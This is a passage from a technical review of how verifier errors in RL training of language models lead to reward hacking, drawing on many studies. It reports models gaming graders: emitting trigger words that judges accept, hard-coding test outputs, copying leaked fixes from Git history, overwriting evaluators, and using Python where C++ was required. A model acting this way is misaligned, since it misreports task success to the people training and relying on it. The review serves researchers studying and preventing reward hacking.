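A perfect verifier would give 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply the average learning signal by *J*, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If *J* is negative, wrong attempts earn more than right ones, so training pushes the model toward the wrong ones.

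Suppose a task has a pass rate of 0.25 and its verifier has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, so that *J* = 0.7. Correct attempts get an average advantage of 0.525, compared with 0.75 under a perfect verifier, and wrong ones get −0.175, compared with −0.25. The verifier accepts 37.5 percent of all attempts, and 40 percent of those it accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction, because a correct attempt is more likely to earn reward than a wrong one.

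GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, which verifier errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts becomes *J*/σ. In the example, σ rises from 0.433 to 0.484, and the gap shrinks from 2.31 to 1.45, 63 percent of its size under a perfect verifier.

Because of this division, the two kinds of error shrink the gap by different amounts. On a hard task with a pass rate of 0.02, an FNR of 0.3 leaves 83 percent of the gap, while an FPR of 0.3 leaves only 21 percent, although *J* is 0.7 in both cases. Wrong attempts are so common on such a task that false positives far outnumber real successes. On an easy task with a pass rate of 0.98, the two percentages are reversed.

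### Random errors, and errors that follow a pattern

The derivation fails if errors depend on something else about the attempt. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the task and the model's output, for example on the format of an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, divides systematic errors into those that a model can learn to trigger and those that it can't.

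| Kind of error | Example in the `median` task | What happens to it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The test server reports the wrong result in 10 percent of runs, whatever the code does. | The error rates stay the same. |
| Systematic, but the model can't learn to trigger it | The tests contain no negative numbers, so they accept an honest repair that fails on them. | The same mistake earns reward every time, but the model doesn't learn to make it more often. |
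| Systematic, and the model can learn to trigger it | A judging model accepts any answer that begins with "Certainly". | The model uses the word more often, and the false positive rate rises. |

Which of the two systematic kinds an error is depends on the model as well as the verifier. If a verifier wrongly rewards answers that begin with "Certainly", a model that never begins an answer that way never gets the reward, so training does not reinforce that opening.

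### How often verifiers err, and in which direction

Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted 53.8 to 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of these answers. In another audit, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

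Judging models tend to err in the opposite direction. The survey gives both error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also gives them for a reward model, a model trained to score answers, from a separate test with artificially corrupted answers.

| Verifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
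| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM shows that not every model-based verifier is too lenient. In Gupta and Joshi's view, whether a verifier leans towards false acceptances or false rejections depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer. In one study that the survey describes, researchers submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock openings like "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and o1 6.0 percent. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of these responses. All four models are now old.

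Software tests accept wrong programs when they cover too few cases. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a much larger set of tests rejected. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject correct patches, and a separate audit by Rajan found tests in the same benchmark that accept wrong ones. An automated attacker found a wrong patch that the tests accepted on 18.4 percent of sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5 percent when it kept revising its attempts. These figures are the share of tasks with an exploitable gap, not false positive rates, because an ordinary model might rarely write the patches that the attacker found.

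Almost all of these measurements use a fixed collection of outputs, but a model's outputs change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which worked without reference answers, rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. An error rate measured before training may therefore be wrong later, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

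### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory of *J* by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of the software tests at several error rates and ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8 percent.

| FPR | FNR | *J* | Problems solved |
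|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1. Answer length may also have contributed to the size of that loss. As a model gets worse, its answers may grow too long and get cut off, and the training software gives cut-off answers no reward even if they were on the right track.

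At *J* = 0.3, false positives do more damage than false negatives, as the formula predicts for problems with low pass rates. Arunkumar and colleagues mention an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage. The formula may also explain this result, because models have high pass rates on many of these grade-school problems.

In theory, as long as *J* is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the level it finally reaches. With *J* = 0.5, training would need about twice as many steps to reach the same point. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, so their experiment shows slower progress but can't confirm that the runs would have ended at the same level. The theory also predicts a permanent loss if the trainer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, because the model settles where the penalty balances the weakened reward. Another study in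 the survey used such a penalty and a fixed number of training steps, which may help explain why random errors lowered its scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

Errors that hit a whole group at once do less harm than the same number of scattered errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. In their main experiment, they reversed all test results in each group of rollouts with a fixed probability *e*. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e* times the correct one. The factor 1 − 2*e* equals *J* because both error rates are *e*.

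With correct tests, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 point of this with up to 20 percent of groups reversed, lost about 2 points at 30 percent and fell substantially at 40 percent. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95 percent interval with 20 percent reversed runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers never reversed the penalty for answers without a code block, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting.

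When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of 10 percent of individual rollouts or tests, the best score fell by about 4 to 5 points, compared with 1 point for whole groups. The exact difference is uncertain because each setting had only two runs, but dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation could explain it. Reversing a whole group leaves its standard deviation unchanged, while scattered errors usually increase it on hard tasks, which shrinks all the advantages. With large groups and a pass rate of 1/8, reversing 10 percent of the groups leaves 80 percent of the average signal, while reversing 10 percent of individual rollouts leaves 66 percent.

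Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, went further and reversed 40 percent of the rewards in mathematics training, which leaves a *J* of only 0.2. Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent, against 75 percent with correct rewards. But Gupta and Joshi note that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were wrong, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4. A positive *J* therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed.

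### Persistent errors that the model does not exploit

Random errors in both directions partly cancel over many rollouts, but the errors caused by a gap in a task's tests do not, because the same wrong program earns reward every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect training, with the main analysis fixed before the data existed.

Zhang trained two groups of five copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. One group earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other earned reward for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The training was otherwise identical. Zhang then evaluated both groups on new problems using the larger kind of test set.

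The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on the new problems was only 0.20 points higher with the stricter tests. In the analysis, the plausible loss from weak tests was at most 0.75 points. Results were similar for two other small models.

Some of the extra reward went to correct programs that the stricter tests rejected because those tests were also flawed. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which a program from the first model earned reward under the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and found that 47.57 percent of the programs were actually wrong. For the other two models, the shares were 45 and 63 percent.

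The false positive rate was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. Training apparently rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to look for gaps in the tests. One likely reason is that each gap was specific to one problem, so there was no shared trick to reinforce. For example, a program that happens to pass three weak tests for sorting a list earns no reward on a problem about dates.

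Persistent errors can do more harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were.

Calculating *J* separately for each task helps to explain this. If the stored answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every right attempt, so the FNR is 1. If the model never gives the stored answer, every attempt fails, the FPR and *J* are both 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. But if 30 percent of the model's wrong attempts match the stored answer, *J* is 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3, and the model learns the wrong answer. A training set can therefore have a high average *J* and still contain tasks that reinforce wrong answers.

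### Errors that the model learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors in one controlled setting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers are easy to check. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. They introduced one kind of error at a time and tracked true performance with a separate, correct verifier.

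True performance followed three patterns: a delay, in which it rose more slowly but reached a similar level; a plateau, in which it stopped improving too early; and a collapse, in which it fell, sometimes almost to zero. Moderate random errors caused delays. False negatives that depended on the answer's format also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected.

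In one extreme case, a verifier rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. It rejected nearly everything at first, until Qwen began answering in Chinese and OLMo began adding repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its text. Both models then learned arithmetic. A model can't adapt this way if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, because it gets no signal there.

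False positives had worse effects. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct number. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer earned reward, so the rewards within each group no longer differed usefully and progress stopped. Two other verifiers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracies.

| Verifier | Final accuracy | Pattern |
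|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | Normal learning |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | Collapse |

In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. In the "python" run, it wrote a short program it couldn't run and made up the output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

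Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to the responses containing it. Suppose that four of eight responses are right, and two of the four wrong ones contain "python". A correct verifier would give each of those two an advantage of −1, so the conditional advantage of "python" is −1. The faulty verifier accepts them along with the four right responses and gives each an advantage of about +0.58, which reinforces the two wrong responses.

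This also suggests why bad habits can displace good ones. A model commits to writing code or doing the arithmetic before it is clear whether the result will be right. If doing the arithmetic succeeds half the time and a "python" response always earns reward, the "python" response has the higher average reward.

Tests with many three-word phrases showed that the trigger's initial frequency also matters. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before doing damage.

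The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the result. If 5 percent of wrong attempts contain a trigger and the verifier makes no other errors, *J* is 0.95. It falls to 0.1 when the share reaches 90 percent. For the verifier that rejected English, *J* started near 0 and rose as the models learned to avoid English. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct number. The initial error rate fell, but the final results were worse, probably because the verifier now rewarded the model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

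Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar effect when partial credit replaced a simple pass or fail. One of their verifiers checked whether the features a model named were enough to determine the access decision, but not whether all of them were relevant. The model learned to name extra features, in one case eight where three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to an average of 0.871. All ten replication runs showed damage in the same direction, although its size varied.

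The same problem can occur in ordinary training when a model acts as the judge. Plesner and colleagues replaced software tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of right answers, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. Each result comes from one run.

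The survey describes more complete failures. In one run, 94.26 percent of the model's responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A model can exploit a verifier more actively by deliberately tampering with tests or files, but these runs required no plan to deceive. The model only had to produce the phrase by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

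### Why these results do not contradict each other

Plesner and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues seem to reach opposite conclusions about imperfect verifiers because they studied different errors. When a trainer reverses rewards at random, a model can raise its chance of a false positive only by giving more wrong answers, and correct answers still earn more reward on average as long as *J* is positive. But when a verifier accepts every response containing "python", the model can earn reward on every task by including that word instead of solving the task.

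Zhang's result lies between these two. The errors were systematic, but the models found no common trigger within 400 steps. A stronger model or a longer run might find one. Zhang makes no claim beyond models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The size of the errors still matters within each kind, as the falling scores in Rad and colleagues' table show.

### What the training record can't reveal

A rising reward is compatible with falling performance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when this happens. Let *a* be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts and *h* the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right attempt, so the share of right attempts is *a*(1 − *h*). This falls while *a* rises if

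*a* × (growth of *h*) > (1 − *h*) × (growth of *a*).

For example, suppose the share of attempts the verifier accepts rises from 60 to 70 percent during training, while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 percent. The reward curve rises by 10 points, but the share of all attempts that are both accepted and correct falls from 54 to 49 percent.

Moya and colleagues also derive when *h* grows. Let *s*ᴿ, *s*ᵂ and *s*ᴺ be the changes in the model's weights that most increase the probability of right attempts, of wrong but accepted attempts, and of rejected attempts. The wrong share of accepted attempts grows exactly when

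(*s*ᵂ − *s*ᴿ) · (*s*ᴿ − *s*ᴺ) + *h* |*s*ᵂ − *s*ᴿ|² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to give right answers instead of rejected ones also favors the accepted errors over right answers. If it is negative, ordinary learning works against the accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with *h*, so accepted errors can help reinforce themselves once they are common. The result assumes a fixed verifier and smooth training without sampling noise, and it applies only to the current weights, which keep changing during training.

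Analysis of the training record alone cannot detect these errors with certainty. Two tasks could have the same prompts and verifier but differ in whether all the accepted answers are right. Training would produce the same rollouts and rewards with the same probabilities in both, so a monitor that uses only this record would raise an alarm equally often. Moya and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors requires additional information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted answers. A person who knows the subject provides this information by reading the rollouts.

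### Random rewards and rising scores

A higher score on a separate benchmark does not prove that the reward was sound either. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so *J* is 0 and the average update from the reward should be zero.

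The gains were much smaller or absent on Llama and OLMo models, some of which got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that GRPO limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, which may favor reasoning styles the model already tended to use. Critics argue that this effect is too small to explain the gains and that stronger models from other families also gain from random rewards.

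The third explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before, in which case training may bring out remembered solutions even if the reward is meaningless. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The dispute is still open, and more than one explanation may be right.

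Experiments with random errors are weak evidence that training tolerates errors if the model would have improved almost as much without a correct verifier. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and its accuracy exceeded 70 percent. The same model reached 72 percent with 40 percent of the rewards reversed, so most of that improvement may not have needed a correct verifier. Rad and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because uninformative rewards produced a gain of only 0.6 points, compared with 8 points for correct rewards.

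A builder can estimate how much of a score gain comes from the environment by repeating the training with random rewards and subtracting the gain from that run. The comparison is stronger if it uses problems published after the model's training data was collected and is repeated on a second model from a different family.

### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Many of the main results come from one run or from one pairing of a model and a judge. Plesner and colleagues tested their models on only 90 problems.

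The runs are also short. One of Egashira and colleagues' runs used at most 128,000 rollouts, while Reflection used more than 100 million to train Beam. A longer run gives a model more chances to find a rare trigger, and a more capable model can produce triggers that a small one can't. But a capable model also solves more tasks correctly, which leaves fewer wrong attempts for a faulty verifier to accept.

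Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no study that measured how verifier errors affect the training of agents. In an environment with files, databases and hundreds of actions, a verifier usually inspects only part of the final state. A model therefore has many more ways to pass without completing the task than it does in arithmetic, where it might add a word to its answer. The small experiments give no estimate of how often this will happen.

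## How models earn reward without doing the task

Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in the verifier or environment instead of doing the task as intended. A hack that works on one task often works on others, so training can spread it more widely than it would an isolated wrong answer.

### What counts as a hack

The `median` task helps separate hacking from three things that resemble it. Hard-coding 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 was a hack, because the model fitted the code to the test and left the function broken.

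Another model might average the two middle numbers without sorting the list first. This is an honest mistake, but the verifier accepts it too if the tests contain only sorted lists. A model could also replace the whole function with a call to the `median` function in Python's standard library. That takes almost no work, but it gives the right result for every list, so it is a legitimate shortcut unless the instruction forbids it. And if the instruction had been only to write "a function that returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4", the hard-coded line would follow a badly written instruction.

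A verifier's verdict can't distinguish reward hacking from an honest mistake. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured hacking as the difference in reward between an exploitable verifier and a secure one. Many of the "hacks" it counted were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the weaker tests missed. Telling the two apart requires reading the rollout and comparing it with the instruction.

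A model can hack its reward without breaking a stated rule or intending to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, does not limit cheating to breaking explicit rules.

### The reference program that always returned success

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that tests the definition, from TMax, a public collection of synthetic command-line tasks. The model had to study a program that decides whether a software version meets a condition, such as being at least 1.0.0, and then write a replacement that supports version comparisons, Boolean operators and parentheses. The program reports its answer through an exit code, where 0 means yes.

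The supplied program was broken and returned 0 in every trial, even when the model asked whether version 0.9.0 was at least 1.0.0. The model wrote that the program "appears to have a bug", then submitted a replacement that returns 0 for any input. The verifier compared the replacement with the broken program and gave full reward because they matched.

This rollout is a hack because the instruction required version comparisons and the replacement makes none. The model had also recognized the fault and still delivered something it had reason to think useless. The rollout is a less clear hack than the hard-coded 2.5, since the model did reproduce the program's behavior, as instructed, and could be read as obeying a badly written task.

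A correct replacement would have scored worse because it would return a failure code for false comparisons, unlike the broken program. If the verifier tested even one false comparison, it would reject every correct solution. Training would then reinforce the constant answer, just as it reinforces a wrong answer when the stored reference answer is wrong. A person given this job could have reported the bug, but this verifier rewarded only agreement with the broken program. The task is therefore unfit for training, whatever one calls the model's behavior.

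### Five kinds of flaw

Most exploitable flaws belong to one of five kinds, apart from faulty references like this one.

| Flaw | How it could appear in the `median` task |
|---|---|
| The answer is within reach | The container also holds a later version of the library, with the bug repaired. |
| The model can alter the grader | The model has permission to change the tests that decide its reward. |
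| The checks cover too little | The tests contain only one list of even length. |
| Nothing enforces a stated prohibition | The instruction forbids other libraries, but no test looks for them. |
| The verifier ignores side effects | The model repairs `median` but deletes another function that the tests never call. |

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the model had to recover scrolling text from a video. It found a readable file containing the expected text but tried to do the task first. Its reconstruction scored 0.368 for similarity to the expected text, below the required 0.85, so it submitted the text from the file and earned full reward.

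In another example, the instructions required a solution written entirely in C++. The model's C++ program kept running out of time, so the model wrote a second program in Python, which found the right answer. The verifier checked that an executable C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, but not that the C++ program had produced the answer. A judge who looked only at the answer would miss the hack, because the model's only violation was using Python.

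In a third case, the sample output in the instruction happened to be the actual answer, and the model copied it after failing to get its own program to work. In all three cases, the model exploited the flaw after an honest attempt failed. Yao and colleagues chose these rollouts as illustrations, so they don't show how common this sequence is.

Weak verifiers were the most common defect GPT-5.4 found when it reviewed the instruction, verifier and container files of environments in three public collections. It rated the verifier too weak in 40.4 percent of environments in TMax, 51.4 percent in TermiGen and 67.2 percent in TerminalTraj-5k. It found only 35.8 percent of the TMax environments free of defects. Claude Opus 4.8 then rated 120 environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. Its verdicts matched for 94 of the 105 environments GPT-5.4 had rated defective but only 6 of the 15 it had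 rated clean, so the share of clean environments may be even lower.

These percentages count opportunities to hack rather than actual hacks. For actual hacks, Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited script-based graders of tool use at rates between 0 and 22.3 percent. They also describe a logic benchmark where the task is to find a general rule, but the grader checks only the labels the rule assigns to given examples. After training, one model skipped the rule and listed the labels on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

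### Answers left in version history

Coding tasks built from real projects are especially prone to leaking the answer, because the correct fix already exists. Builders restore the project to its state before the fix, but Git, the program that records the project's versions, may still hold the later ones. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes this problem in SWE-Bench Pro, where models searched the local Git history for the fix.

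Models can also look up answers online. According to NIST, Scale AI found models doing this on benchmarks. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, calls leaked solutions a recurring failure in repair tasks. In its examples, the model took published fixes from newer releases, online copies of the project and discussions of the original bug. Xiaomi says it removed all later versions from each task's Git history and cut off network access. By its count, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts.

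In a less favorable outside account, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo model had leaks in their Git logs. The figure probably comes from a post on MiMo by the testing company Vals AI, which they link to, but they don't explain how the leaks were counted or whether each one revealed a complete repair. They also plan to offer audits of such environments, so they have an interest in the problem.

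If the figure is right, either Xiaomi's cleaning failed for most of the released environments or the company released uncleaned versions. The low hack rate could still be accurate, because a model may not use a leaked answer, and Xiaomi told its model not to retrieve existing solutions and gave confirmed hacks no reward. But Xiaomi could only confirm the hacks it detected. Neither number measures the share of rewarded rollouts that used a leaked answer, which is what matters for training.

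### Changes that nobody asked for

A model can also do everything the instruction asks and cause damage elsewhere. Computer scientists call the requested result the postcondition, and the frame condition is the requirement that nothing else change. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether the verifiers for two well-known sets of tasks check both.

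AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses real business software. Abrich started with correct solutions and introduced one error at a time. Some errors left out requested work or changed a requested value, while others added an unrequested change. A separate check of the stored data then showed whether each error had taken effect.

AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93 such runs, and the other 9 were harmless because the default value was already correct.

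Some AppWorld tests miss unrequested changes. One task asks the model to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. When Abrich edited a run to send one request twice, the tests still passed, because they checked which coworkers received requests but not how many each received. Across 48 tasks, repeating the last action produced six confirmed duplicates that passed, all in two families of tasks. The tests in three other families rejected such duplicates.

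In WorkArena, Abrich filled in a form field that the task never mentioned. When the verifier ran only once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 edited runs. A script on the web page was supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. Running the verifier after every field caught some extra entries but missed all eight in which a text or reference field came last. An audit by Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts for WorkArena, but it covered only failed runs, where this flaw can't appear.

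Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't show how often the flaw occurs in practice. But the mistake is realistic, since 29 failed runs by AppWorld's baseline models contained a repeated payment request. Another 48 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result.

At least three published training methods use the AppWorld tasks with the payment flaw. A duplicate earns the same reward as a correct run, so Abrich concludes that training neither corrects the mistake nor encourages it. That holds only if duplicates don't affect the chance of success. Suppose that 10 percent of requests fail without an error message. A model that sends each request once succeeds 90 percent of the time, while one that sends each request twice succeeds 99 percent of the time. Training would then favor duplicates because the reward doesn't account for their side effects.

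### When honest work pays too little

Whether a model learns to exploit a flaw depends partly on how often its honest attempts succeed. Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1, and that a model attempts a hack in 10 percent of its rollouts and half of those attempts succeed. If honest rollouts succeed 5 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. Hacking attempts score 0.405 above that on average and honest ones 0.045 below, so training reinforces hacking. If honest rollouts succeed 80 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.77 and hacking attempts score 0.27 below it on average, so training discourages hacking.

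An experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, fits this calculation. The model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first hacks failed, so it went back to trying to solve the tasks, but it still rarely earned reward that way and began hacking again, this time successfully. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, hacked in 99.9 percent of rollouts and solved only 1.2 percent of the tasks.

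Models hack more on hard tasks even without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. The file system contained planted flaws, such as a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code, and software recorded each time a model used one. Five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination. For most models and puzzles, the share of games in which the model hacked rose at each step in difficulty.

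Some of the harder puzzles also take longer, which gives a model more time to find the flaw. Extra time can't explain an increase in the word game Wordle, which the researchers made harder by allowing fewer guesses.

Three of the models played sequences of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the models remembered where the solution was.

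Explicitly telling models not to hack lowered the hack rate for all five models in Roth and colleagues' experiment but did not bring it to zero. Such instructions helped even less in 2025 tests by the research group METR, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Models hacked in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 70 percent when METR added "Please do not reward hack", and 95 percent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

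Hack rates also depend on the kind of flaw. In Roth and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28 percent of its game sequences. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of sequences and tampered with them in 5.7 percent. A model that passes a test for one kind of hack may still be prone to another.

### Rare hacks and competing rewards

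A hack can be rare at first. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, which runs a marketplace for environments, trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts. The reward combined a visible part for following the instructions with a hidden part, not mentioned in the prompt, for using one particular word.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. At first, "whisper" appeared in 84 percent of the stories, "midnight" in 1.56 percent, "copper" in 0.31 percent and "Tuesday" in 0.16 percent. "Midnight" appeared in half of the stories after 18 training steps, and "copper" reached the same level after 45. Even "Tuesday" reached 47.7 percent by the end of the 100-step run.

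The lowest starting rates are rough estimates, since 0.16 and 0.31 percent would match one and two occurrences in 640 stories. The delay occurs because, at a rate of 0.16 percent, only about 18 percent of batches of 128 stories contain the word. When a story does contain it, that story stands out from the rest of its group and gets a large advantage. Prime Intellect concludes that no nonzero starting rate is low enough to be safe, although a hack with a rate of one in a million might never appear in a run this short.

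Other runs kept the hidden reward for the word "silver" and changed how the visible reward worked.

| Visible reward | Its level during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 0.67, rising to 0.95 | 58 |
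| Average of seven checks | 0.72, rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible reward could not improve, because the task was either impossible or already solved. When the visible reward could still improve, part of each update went toward the visible task instead of the hack. Moderate difficulty only delayed the hack. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since each configuration appears to have had one run.

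Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by banning the letter "v", which appears in "silver", but this made the hack spread faster. The ban made the visible task so much harder that its reward stopped rising, and the hidden reward became the easier one to pursue.

Easy tasks encouraged hacking in Prime Intellect's setup but not in Roth and colleagues' games, because the hacks earn different rewards. In the games, a hack is another way to get the same win, so a model that wins easily doesn't need it. The hidden word in Prime Intellect's setup earns extra reward even after the model has solved the task, much like a small speed bonus on a saturated task.

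### One flaw shared by many tasks

A flaw does more damage if many tasks share it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant.

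The mechanism follows from the advantage. Let *u* be the share of problems on which the verifier accepts a given wrong answer, and let *V* be the average pass rate. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage is 1 − *V* (before any division by the standard deviation), and elsewhere it is −*V*. All problems use the same weights, so a change made for one also affects the others. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often everywhere and the effects carry over equally, the average push is

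*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*.

At a pass rate of 0.4, training would suppress an error that earns reward on 10 percent of problems and amplify one that earns reward on 90 percent. As the pass rate rises, training can begin to suppress an error it previously amplified.

Before training, wrong answers held 12.8 percent of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. After training, this share averaged 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0 percent when all 64 problems shared one. Accuracy was 97.4 percent in the first case and 84.0 percent in the second. When each problem had separate parameters, sharing the wrong answer made no difference.

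The increase to 16.0 percent is uncertain, because one of the ten runs reached 56 percent and the median was only about 11 percent. But at three times the learning rate, the percentage rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training was stable, but whether hacking rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate.

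This mechanism also helps explain why Zhang's weak tests did little harm. Only one problem's tests accepted the error, and training on all the other problems discouraged it, whereas no problem discouraged the "python" trigger. Environment builders often generate thousands of tasks from one template or grade them with one script, so all of those tasks can share a single flaw.

### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

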